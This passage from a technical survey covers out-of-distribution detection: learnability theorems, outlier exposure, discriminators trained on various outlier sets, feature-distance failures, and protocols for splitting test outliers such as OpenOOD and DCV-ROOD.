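Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that enlarging H does not solve the problem. They allow every possible reject function and also consider a weaker requirement, *non-uniform* learnability, in which the number of samples the algorithm needs may depend on the particular source. Under *uniform* learnability, one sample size must be enough for all pairs. Disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability, which disproves a conjecture in the 2022 paper.

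The proof starts with a source that is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose an algorithm draws 10,000 samples and returns a region to accept. The region has to cover most of the interval, because the algorithm rejects any source input that falls outside it.

Now suppose we change the source slightly by cutting a gap one billionth wide around a point y in the interval and moving the missing probability to a distant point. We then put all the outliers at y. The supports are disjoint, so a perfect rule exists. But the chance that any of 10,000 samples from the original source would have landed in the gap is about one in 100,000. The algorithm therefore almost always receives data that the unbroken interval could also have produced, and returns the same region as before. If y is in that region, the algorithm accepts every outlier.

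The algorithm could reject a share r of the interval to guard against gaps. It would still accept some y with a probability of at least 1 − r, so its error would be at least α(1 − r) if the source has a gap at y, and at least (1 − α)r if the source has no gap. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at r = α, where both equal α(1 − α). With equal numbers of source inputs and outliers, every algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least 25% on some pair. Drawing more samples does not help, because a narrower gap would be just as hard to detect with the larger sample.

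Outliers that all fall in a very narrow gap are contrived, although Garov and Chaudhuri note that the construction can be modified to use only continuous distributions. A dog of a breed missing from the training photographs poses a milder form of the same problem.

### Conditions that make detection learnable

The problem disappears if every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from the support of the source. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a training sample and reject the rest. It never accepts an outlier, and it accepts more of the source as the training set grows. This is a one-nearest-neighbour detector, which in OD-test did well on small grey images and poorly on photographs.

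Such a guarantee may be of little use for photographs because of the number of samples it requires. When the source has a diameter of at most R, Garov and Chaudhuri cover it with fewer than (2√d × R/τ)^d small cubes, where d is the number of input values. One sample in a cube is enough to accept the whole cube. If R is ten times τ, the limit is 800 cubes for two input values and about 10^9,353 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. Like the bound of Lau and colleagues, this is a worst-case bound, and real photographs would need far fewer cubes.

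Smooth densities can replace a known distance between the source and the outliers. Suppose the source density never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance and is 0.1 at some point x. If the supports are disjoint, the source density must be zero wherever outliers occur, so the nearest outlier is at least 0.1 away from x. The algorithm can then estimate the source density and accept the regions where it is high enough. If the outlier density is smooth instead, few outliers can lie close to the source, and accepting a small ball around each training sample works.

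| What the developer knows, besides disjoint supports | Learnable with enough samples? | Does one sample size work for every pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| Outliers lie more than τ from the source | Yes | Only if the source has a known maximum size |
| The source or the outlier density is smooth, with known constants | Yes | Only if the source has a known maximum size |
| The source has a density and its support is convex (without dents or holes) | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

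Fang and colleagues reach a compatible result differently. If the number of possible source distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if each source has a single rule in H that is almost the best possible both on that source and on every outlier distribution that may accompany it. They conclude that no one should expect a universal detector. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic, and suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. The developer must find out or assume which properties a particular application has.

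### Every score has outliers it cannot detect

The theorems so far concern learning from a finite sample. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, even when the source distribution is known exactly, any detector that scores a single input does no better than chance against some outlier distributions. The only condition is that the score gives the same value to different inputs often enough to matter.

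Suppose the source data are rolls of a fair die, and each roll's score is its probability. Every face scores 1/6, so the score cannot distinguish a fair roll from a roll of a loaded die that always shows six. A developer who expects this loaded die can instead reject every six, which catches all of its rolls but also rejects one fair roll in six. This rule is useless against another die that shows six one time in six and one the rest of the time, because it rejects that die's rolls exactly as often as fair ones.

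The general proof builds outliers in the same way, keeping the distribution of scores fixed while changing which inputs produce each score. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the rule that rejects x when |x| exceeds 2 worked well on both outlier sets. But it rejects outliers drawn only from the positive half of the source distribution no more often than it rejects source inputs, because |x| has the same distribution for both.

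Such outliers are odd because each one, taken singly, is an ordinary source input. Zhang and colleagues do not think real outliers are like this. They consider it reasonable to assume that image sets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. They think density models that assign higher density to house numbers have estimated the density badly. They conclude from the theorem that comparing detectors means little without specifying the relevant outliers. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) supports this conclusion, since it derives detectors from assumed outlier distributions and different assumptions lead to different detectors.

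### What changes when the developer has one outlier set

The learnability theorems assume that the algorithm sees no outliers during training. But the theorem about scores concerns the finished detector, so it also applies to a binary classifier, whatever data the developer trained it on.

If the training outliers come from the same distribution as those in deployment, detection becomes ordinary binary classification, and the usual guarantees apply. If they come from a different distribution, the gap argument still works. For example, if the algorithm gets a million training outliers at the point 2 and the unseen outliers are at y, its training data will almost certainly look the same with or without the gap.

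Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derive a bound for a detector trained on source data and one set of outliers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error in use ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) + β

Here M is the number of training examples, the complexity term measures how flexible the detector is, and β is a constant. More data shrinks the square root, and successful training brings the first two terms close to zero, but the shift error remains. It is the largest error on the data in use among all the rules that are best on the training data.

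In the toy case with red circles as the source and blue squares as training outliers, "accept anything red" and "accept any circle" both classify the training data perfectly. If the unseen outliers are red squares, the first rule accepts all of them, and this determines the shift error. Adding a few red triangles to the training outliers would eliminate that rule, which even a million more blue squares would not do. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that adding new kinds of outlier can only remove rules from the set of best ones, so the shift error cannot rise. However, their theorem compares upper bounds, and a detector with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily make fewer errors.

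### Tuning on one outlier set

A developer who fits only a few constants still has to choose outliers to fit them on. Mondal and colleagues found that rankings changed between OpenOOD's tuning sets with both a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18.

The choice of tuning set can also make a detector better on one kind of outlier and worse on another. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, PLF, the detector with seven tuned numbers, reached an AUROC of 95.4% on pictures of textures after tuning on noise, and 90.3% after tuning on classes left out of the classifier's training. On SSB-hard, a set of near outliers, tuning on noise gave the lower score, 64.5% compared with 73.8% after tuning on the left-out classes.

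Tuning on left-out classes is the remedy that Mondal and colleagues propose, because it requires no outlier set at all. It works as follows.

1. Pick some of the source classes at random and train a copy of the classifier on the others. For CIFAR-10, the number left out ranges from one to five, with ten random choices for each, which makes 50 copies.
2. For each copy, treat images of the left-out classes as outliers and images of the remaining classes as source inputs, in equal numbers.
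3. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all copies that leave out the same number of classes.
4. Repeat the measurement on freshly drawn images, and keep the number of left-out classes, with its settings, that does best.
5. Use those settings with the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes.

Tuning on left-out classes gave its clearest gains over tuning on artificial data, in detectors with several settings. The artificial data was either noise or source images altered slightly to mislead the classifier. On the two CIFAR sources, PLF and VRA each did best with left-out classes on 10 of 12 combinations of source and outlier set. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, PLF did best with left-out classes on three of five outlier sets and VRA on two. For detectors with one setting, no tuning method was consistently best. ASH, for example, averaged 89.4%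 on a 200-class version of ImageNet after tuning on the altered images, against 88.4% with left-out classes.

The real outliers that OpenOOD provides for tuning make a more demanding comparison. The table gives the AUROC for the full ImageNet with the ResNet-50.

| Detector | Near outliers, tuned on real outliers | Near outliers, tuned on left-out classes | Far outliers, tuned on real outliers | Far outliers, tuned on left-out classes |
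|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 71.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |
| VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |

Detectors tuned on left-out classes do about as well on near outliers as those tuned on real outliers, except with VRA, and worse on far ones. The pattern is the same on the 200-class version, where all five detectors lose 1.0 to 3.3 points on far outliers. Some of this loss may come from the comparison itself, because OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far test sets. This gave the detectors tuned on real outliers an advantage on far outliers.

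Mondal and colleagues assume that left-out classes lie close to the source, and that settings which separate these hard cases will also work for easier ones. The losses on far outliers suggest that the second assumption holds only approximately. The method also assumes that a classifier trained on fewer classes behaves much like the full one, which becomes less plausible as more classes are left out. It needs a source with labelled classes, and training all the copies of the classifier takes time, which Mondal and colleagues expect to be a problem for large language models.

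Performance on left-out classes is also an imperfect guide to performance on real outliers. For ASH and PLF on the 200-class ImageNet, the procedure selected ten as the number of classes to leave out. Of the four numbers tried, ten gave the lowest average AUROC on the real outlier sets, although the best was only about 0.9 points higher.

Left-out classes usually share the source's cameras, image sizes and processing, so differences in how the two sets were collected cannot influence the tuning. This also means that the left-out classes contain no examples of a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar image format. Averaging over fifty random splits of CIFAR-10 reduces the effect of any one split, but all fifty come from the same collection, so they are not fifty independently drawn outlier sets.

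## Training on more varied outliers, or on none

In OD-test, each binary classifier learned from only one outlier set, and some of those sets were as narrow as handwritten digits. The failures could therefore be due to the choice of outliers rather than the classifier. Photographs of thousands of subjects should rule out many more shortcuts than pictures of house numbers do. Training on more varied outliers works well for detecting far outliers but much less well for near ones. The opposite approach is to fit the detector on source data alone, so that it has no training outliers to overfit to.

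### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains a model on its ordinary task and on a large, varied set of outliers at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the usual loss:

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over source examples + λ × average of ℓ_OE(f(x′)) over training outliers

For a classifier with K classes, ℓ_OE is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and an even split:

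ℓ_OE = −(1/K) × [log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)]

With ten classes, this term is lowest, at 2.30, when the network gives every class 10%. If it gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, the term is 4.15, so training makes the network less confident on that outlier. The constant λ weights this term against classifying the source data correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and chose these values using validation outliers kept separate from the test outliers. The finished detector still puts a threshold on the highest class probability.

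They fine-tuned already trained networks this way and tested them on outlier sets not used in training. The table gives the average AUROC over those sets.

| Source | Training outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| TinyImagenet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
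| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | Wikipedia sentences | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6% | 89.3% |

ImageNet-22K is a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, used here without the 1,000 categories of the usual version. Some of the gains extended to images very different from the training outliers. For example, after training with ordinary photographs as outliers, the SVHN classifier could detect letters from street scenes and emojis.

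The variety of the outliers seems to matter. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as the training outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

These results don't show how a binary classifier would do with the same outliers, because outlier exposure also uses the classifier's confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the binary discrimination and the confidence separately.

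### House numbers, OpenImages and Tiny Images as training outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues used a network with eleven outputs for CIFAR-10. Ten are for classifying the photograph, and the last is a binary discriminator between source images and training outliers. The two tasks have separate losses but share every layer below the outputs. They trained the network with SVHN, OpenImages and 80 Million Tiny Images in turn as the outliers. The table gives the FPR95 of the discriminator alone, and lower is better.

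| Outliers in the test | Trained on SVHN | Trained on OpenImages | Trained on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0% (same set) | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Classroom photographs (LSUN) | 95.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Uniform noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothed noise | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 80.2% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.5% | 24.7% |
| OpenImages | 85.2% | 0.04% (same set) | 25.6% |
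| Tiny Images | 66.8% | 53.9% | 4.6% (same set) |
| Average over unseen sets | 73.0% | 19.6% | 7.6% |

With SVHN as the training outliers, the discriminator had an AUROC of 100% on new house numbers but averaged 58.5% on the seven unseen sets. It scored 37.3% on classroom photographs and 38.6% on uniform noise, so it usually rated those outliers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary classifier's confidence, with no outlier training, worked better on the same seven sets, with an average FPR95 of 66.4% compared with 73.0% for the discriminator.

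Training on OpenImages removed nearly all of these failures, on noise and faces as well as on photographs of objects. The averages in the last row cover partly different sets, but the improvement also holds on the five sets that were unseen for all three discriminators, where the averages are 71.7%, 15.7% and 5.3%.

The exception is CIFAR-100. After training on nearly nine million OpenImages photographs, the discriminator still accepted 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images, about as many as the one trained on house numbers. A plain classifier, scored by its confidence, accepted 60.4%. The gap in AUROC is larger, with 68.3% for the discriminator and 89.6% for the plain classifier. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain this, because the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 varied by only about one percentage point over five runs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10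 as the unseen outliers, the discriminator's AUROC was 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

A likely reason is that the two CIFAR datasets were collected in the same way and OpenImages was collected differently. A discriminator can separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages partly by how the images were gathered and shrunk, and CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images in that respect. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same interpolation method for all the images, but this may not remove every such difference.

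Tiny Images offers no such shortcut, since CIFAR-10 was drawn from that collection. The discriminator has to learn something about the subjects of the photographs, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 rises to 94.8%. But CIFAR-100 also came from Tiny Images, so it is hardly a third distribution for this discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the training outliers, but millions of others collected the same way remained. OpenImages is a fairer test, and the discriminator accepted 25.6% of its images. The discriminator trained on OpenImages also received stronger random changes to its training images, so the outliers are not the only difference between the two discriminators.

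The advantage of Tiny Images also disappears when the source is CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes leave a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. On the five datasets that neither discriminator saw in training, the average FPR95 is 25.9% with Tiny Images and 21.2% with OpenImages. Even the discriminator trained on Tiny Images accepts 82.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

Varied outliers from the same collection as the source can work very well when the source is a coherent group. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used nine broad classes of animals from ImageNet as the source and the rest of ImageNet as training outliers. The discriminator's FPR95 averaged 2.7% over flowers, aircraft, cars and two kinds of noise, compared with 36.7% for a plain classifier. Its highest FPR95 was 10.1%, on flowers.

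### Adding the classifier's confidence

The shared network's ten class outputs can make up for some of the discriminator's failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying the discriminator's output by the highest class probability, which gives a score that is high only when both are high. The class labels don't depend on the choice of outliers, so the two parts often fail on different images.

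The next table shows the FPR95 of each part and of their product, with CIFAR-10 as the source.

| Training outliers | Unseen outliers | Discriminator | Class confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Uniform noise | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | Classroom photographs | 95.7% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| SVHN | Smoothed noise | 5.8% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | Faces | 80.2% | 79.6% | 79.7% |
| OpenImages | CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
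| OpenImages | SVHN | 4.7% | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| OpenImages | Faces | 0.9% | 28.5% | 1.8% |

The product performs about as well as the better of its two parts in every row. The product doesn't help with the faces in the fourth row, because both parts accept them.

Averaged over all seven unseen sets, the product lowers FPR95 from 73.0% to 46.3% with SVHN and from 19.6% to 16.0% with OpenImages. With Tiny Images it only falls from 7.6% to 7.5%, because the discriminator was already better than the classifier on nearly every set.

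Confidence can also make the score worse. With CIFAR-100 as the source and OpenImages as the training outliers, the FPR95 on house numbers rises from 10.8% to 37.3%. The classifier labels only 77% of CIFAR-100 images correctly and has low confidence on many others, so the threshold must be low to accept 95% of them, which also lets many house numbers through.

Sharing layers with the discriminator also makes the classifier's confidence better at detecting outliers. With OpenImages, the average FPR95 using class confidence was 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for a classifier trained alone, even though the classifier's loss doesn't penalize confidence on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the features the network learns from training the discriminator.

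### When a few outlier images are enough

A detector may need far fewer than nine million outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) treated one class of an image set as the source and its other classes as unseen outliers. They trained an ordinary binary classifier to separate the source class from random photographs that showed none of those other classes. On 30 ImageNet classes, 64 random photographs were enough for the classifier to beat all earlier methods, including one that used tens of thousands of outliers. On CIFAR-10, 128 photographs made it competitive with the best methods that used no outliers.

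With all the available outliers, the binary classifier had an average AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on ImageNet. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the classifier needed 256 outliers to beat the best other methods on ImageNet, and that a single well-chosen outlier image can give reasonable results.

Ruff and colleagues suspect that photographs are so informative because each one contains features at several scales, from the outline of an object to the texture of its surface. To test this, they blurred the 64 outlier images, which removes the fine detail first. Detection on ImageNet got worse quickly, even with slight blurring. This result fits their explanation, but blurring only the outliers also gives the classifier a new shortcut, which is to reject whatever looks blurred.

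They also compared the ordinary classifier with one that learns a compact region. If φ(x) is the list of features that a network computes for x, this second classifier sets

probability of "source" = exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

It therefore accepts feature values inside a ball around zero, while an ordinary classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. The ball-shaped boundary did better with very few outlier photographs, but the ordinary classifier did better with more. On handwritten digits, the ball-shaped boundary did better at every level of blurring. The distance rule in the one-dimensional example had the same advantage over the density ratio, because it also rejected inputs on the side with no training outliers.

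The small numbers of images are less surprising given how varied the images are. Sixty-four random pictures from a collection of some 21,000 categories will nearly all show different things, so they sample far more kinds of outlier than a thousand pictures of house numbers. However, when Ruff and colleagues drew all the outliers from a single category, detection was worse than with many categories but still surprisingly good, so variety of subject cannot be the whole explanation.

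These tests are easier than OD-test in two ways. First, the training outliers and the unseen outliers come from the same parent collection, either Tiny Images or ImageNet, so the detector faces new classes in images that were gathered the same way. Second, the source is a single class, such as horses, which a network can learn to recognise directly. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* reports that the detector needs more outlier images to do its best when the source combines many classes and the outliers come from one left-out class. Ruff and colleagues do not present training on outliers as a general solution, and they call for harder benchmarks.

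Training on a few known anomalies can be harmful if they are all of one kind. Lau and colleagues' network traffic detectors, for example, did worse than chance on new types of attack after training on one known type.

### Pretrained features and a narrow source

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports the best recent result for training on outliers. Its source dataset is photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four of them diseases and one healthy. All the networks started from weights trained to classify ImageNet. The training outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. Shah tested the detectors on cars, textures and flowers, none of which they had trained on. The table gives the AUROC.

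| Detector | Outliers used | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate yes-or-no outputs | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy score, fine-tuned | 1,600 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra "outlier" class | 1,600 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The last detector is the "none of the above" class, and in theory its outlier probability ranks images in the same order as a binary classifier would. Its FPR95 on flowers was 0.1%. The method that failed in OD-test therefore detected these unseen outliers almost perfectly, after training on far fewer outlier images than the OpenImages discriminator.

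Shah treats the result as an upper bound because developers seldom have labelled outliers when they start to train a network. That does not explain why the extra class beat outlier exposure and the energy score, which used the same 1,600 pictures. Some of the difference probably comes from how the networks were trained. The network with the extra class learned its classes and outliers together from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from a trained leaf classifier and changed it slowly. Shah also tried outlier exposure without a trained classifier, but the training was unstable with only about 10,000 images.

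It is also unusually easy to draw a boundary around the source dataset, because all of its images show apple leaves. A detector that learned to recognise a leaf filling the frame would reject cars, textures and most flowers. Shah lists other crops among the inputs such a system would meet in an orchard, but did not test any. A pear leaf would be a much nearer outlier than a flower, and the 1,600 training pictures probably include little that resembles a pear leaf.

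Pretrained features can help without training on any outliers. Shah scored images by their distance from the five nearest training images in the ordinary leaf classifier's feature space, which gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers. Fine-tuning with the energy score raised the AUROC to 98%.

### Generated outliers

Developers who lack real outliers can try to generate them. In *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual approach of training an image generator on the source data and then picking the generated images that look least like it. The generator learns only from source data, so some of the chosen images still show source classes, such as horses in CIFAR-10. Labelling those images as outliers trains the detector to reject horses. Detection got steadily worse as Zheng, Wang and colleagues raised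 the share of such images in the training outliers.

The method does not directly use the generated images as outliers for the real source. A generator turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image.

1. They divide the latent vectors into two regions that do not overlap. One surrounds a set of fixed centres, one for each source class, and the other lies further away.
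2. They use a generator that roughly preserves distances, so that images from the two regions do not overlap either. The first group becomes an artificial source and the second a set of artificial outliers.
3. The detector learns to separate these two groups, while a further loss makes its features for the artificial source match its features for the real one.

If both parts of the third step succeed, the detector's features for the artificial outliers also lie apart from those for the real source, even when some of them look like horses to a person. Zheng and colleagues report that their method's average FPR95 was lower than that of an earlier generator-based method by 12 points on CIFAR-10, 18 on CIFAR-100 and 21 on ImageNet. They describe the results as competitive with outlier exposure on real images.

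The guarantee covers the artificial outliers, but it does not establish which real outliers resemble them. A generator trained on ten classes of photographs gets no information about X-rays or printed text, so the developer still has to test the detector on other kinds of outliers.

### A cost of outlier exposure

Training a classifier to be unsure about many kinds of image can make it worse at recognising familiar things in unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most sets of images from new classes, but not handwritten digits. They also tested both networks on pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes from other collections, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these pictures by more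 than 10%.

They also found lower accuracy with outlier exposure on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but others did not. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it, and Shah's leaf classifier did not get worse either. Those two comparisons used undamaged photographs from the original source, so they do not contradict the larger drop in accuracy on damaged ones. A separate discriminator output might preserve some of the lost accuracy, because its loss does not directly push the class probabilities towards an even split.

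### Scores that need no outliers

A detector fitted only on source data cannot learn the peculiarities of one outlier set. The most common such detectors take an ordinary classifier and use either its confidence or the distance of its features from those of the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether an image came from a different distribution. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one familiar class over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual the image is in terms of features learned only to separate those classes.

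A classifier can have low confidence on images from its training classes and high confidence on outliers. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have their own class, and a good classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual 1,000, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three outlier sets, the softmax score's FPR95 averaged 66.5%.

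The same problem occurs in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on data like its training data, but its FPR95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions. It is less clear that accepting these pairs is a fault, because they pose the same task and a user may well prefer an answer to a rejection.

### Why feature distance misses outliers

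A classifier's features may not contain the information that a detector needs. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. The task did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. A standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs.

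That detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average after allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

squared distance = smallest value over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary together within classes.

The distance may miss an outlier even when the features contain the information needed to detect it. Suppose that the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that an outlier differs from the source by 3 in a single feature. The distance computed on that feature alone gives an AUROC of about 97%. With 512 features, as in the last layer of a ResNet-18, the squared distance of a source image has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. The outlier adds only 9 to that mean,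 so the AUROC falls to about 58%.

The developer could keep only the useful feature, but would need outliers to identify it. Li and colleagues grouped each network's features into principal components, the combinations that vary most, and used outliers to decide how many to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs significantly worse. A binary classifier fitted on D_v selects features in a similar way and has the same weakness. A distance fitted without outliers gives weight to all features, which avoids selecting the wrong ones.

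Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's features for both source images and the test outliers to measure how much information the features contain. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This slightly overstates the result, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. Still, the linear classifier has an advantage over detectors without access to the test outliers, and it consistently outperformed the best of the usual scores on ImageNet-OOD.

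### More data and larger models

Researchers sometimes divide a model's uncertainty into a part due to ambiguous data and a part due to having seen too little data, called *epistemic uncertainty*. Epistemic uncertainty, commonly estimated with ensembles of networks, seems better suited to detecting outliers, but Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the source data grow. A cat-dog classifier trained on unlimited source data would be certain of its parameters and have no epistemic uncertainty, but aeroplanes would still be outliers. In an experiment with three classes and a method that represents uncertainty only in the last layer, more training data made detection worse, until performance was close to that of a single ordinary network.

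Larger models trained on more varied data do better. The softmax score's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with a DINOv2 network trained on images from across the internet. Li and colleagues recommend such pretraining for anyone using a classifier for detection, but add that the features improve slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the linear classifier trained on the test outliers was still more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

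Pretraining also makes it harder to know which outliers are unseen. Some of the best models in a comparison of 54 were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before training on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K. These models detected ImageNet-OOD much better than others with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Even if the developer of such a model fitted the detector on source data alone, the network had already been trained on the test outliers.

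### What the right question requires

A score can help detect outliers even if it measures something other than whether an input is an outlier. On CIFAR-100, confidence did better than a discriminator trained on nearly nine million outliers, and it takes no extra computation. Li and colleagues show that such scores fail in predictable cases and that no adjustment they tried removes the failures, but their evidence does not show that training on outliers is generally safer.

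They would prefer methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the density ratio, and source data contain no information about the density of the outliers. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with scores that use the source density alone by considering a density model of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, where cats and dogs are equally common. The model gives an average dog a hundredth of the density of an average cat, because it spreads the same probability over a hundred times as many breeds. The score would therefore rank dogs as far more suspicious than cats, although both are in the source data. Whether a fox should count as more suspicious than either depends on what the developer wants to reject, which the developer has to specify through example outliers or an assumption about them.

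## Choosing test outliers and reporting the results

A developer with a pool of example outliers has to decide which to train on and which to keep for testing. Shuffling the images and setting some aside, as one does with ordinary data, puts images from every collection on both sides of the split, so the test measures only how well the detector recognises collections it was trained on. The CIFAR-10 discriminator trained on OpenImages, for example, rejected nearly all new OpenImages photographs but accepted most CIFAR-100 images, a failure that a shuffled split would not have revealed.

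### Dividing outliers by collection

The developer should hold out whole collections, meaning all the images that came from one source, such as one camera, website or hospital, and were processed the same way. Datasets with different names can belong to one collection, as CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images do.

A developer may need outliers to fit a binary classifier's weights, choose its threshold and test it. With six collections of outliers, the developer can train on four, set the threshold on the fifth and test on the sixth, then swap the last two. There are 15 ways to choose the pair left out of training, so 15 trained networks give 30 results, five for each test collection. Setting the threshold on source data alone reduces the number of networks to six, each trained on five collections and tested on the sixth.

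These results evaluate the training procedure rather than the deployed network, which would normally train on all six collections and leave none for testing. A seventh collection, left unused until the end, can test that network. It also guards against indirect tuning on the test collections, which happens when a developer tries fifty designs and keeps the one with the best rotated score.

### What OpenOOD holds out

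The public benchmark OpenOOD follows part of this principle. *OpenOOD* (2022) divides the outliers into near sets, which differ from the source only in what the images show, and far sets, which also differ obviously in style. The current protocol, in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), assigns outliers to each source as follows.

| Source | Near test outliers | Far test outliers | Training outliers | Tuning outliers |
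|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImagenet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 held-out TinyImagenet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImagenet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 held-out TinyImagenet classes |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

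The tuning outliers are separate from the test outliers, but in every row they come from a collection that also supplies a test set. This matters little for detectors with one tuned constant, which Lee and Kang found were not overrated on average. A binary classifier fitted on the tuning outliers, however, would have trained on images from one of its test collections. The simplest correction is to leave TinyImagenet or OpenImage-O out of the average for any detector that learned much from the tuning outliers.

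OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" version, which adds pictures of the source classes in a changed style and counts them as source data. A detector that rejects these pictures gets a lower score.

### Cross-validation over outlier classes

A developer with only one outlier collection can still rotate which of its classes are held out for testing. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) propose a cross-validation scheme for this in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*. Each fold contains every source class in its usual proportion, while each outlier class goes entirely into one fold. With five folds and 100 outlier classes, a detector trains on four-fifths of the source images and 80 outlier classes, and is tested on the remaining source images and the other 20 outlier classes. This repeats until every fold has served as the test set.

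When the source and outliers come from a single dataset with broad classes and subclasses, the choice of classes can make the test too easy. A detector trained on cocker spaniels and labradors will probably reject birds much more easily than huskies. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues therefore take some outlier classes from every broad class. They also include every subclass of the source in every fold. Otherwise, a detector for a system that recognises dogs might be trained without any shih-tzus and then reject one, which the test would wrongly count as a fault of the method.

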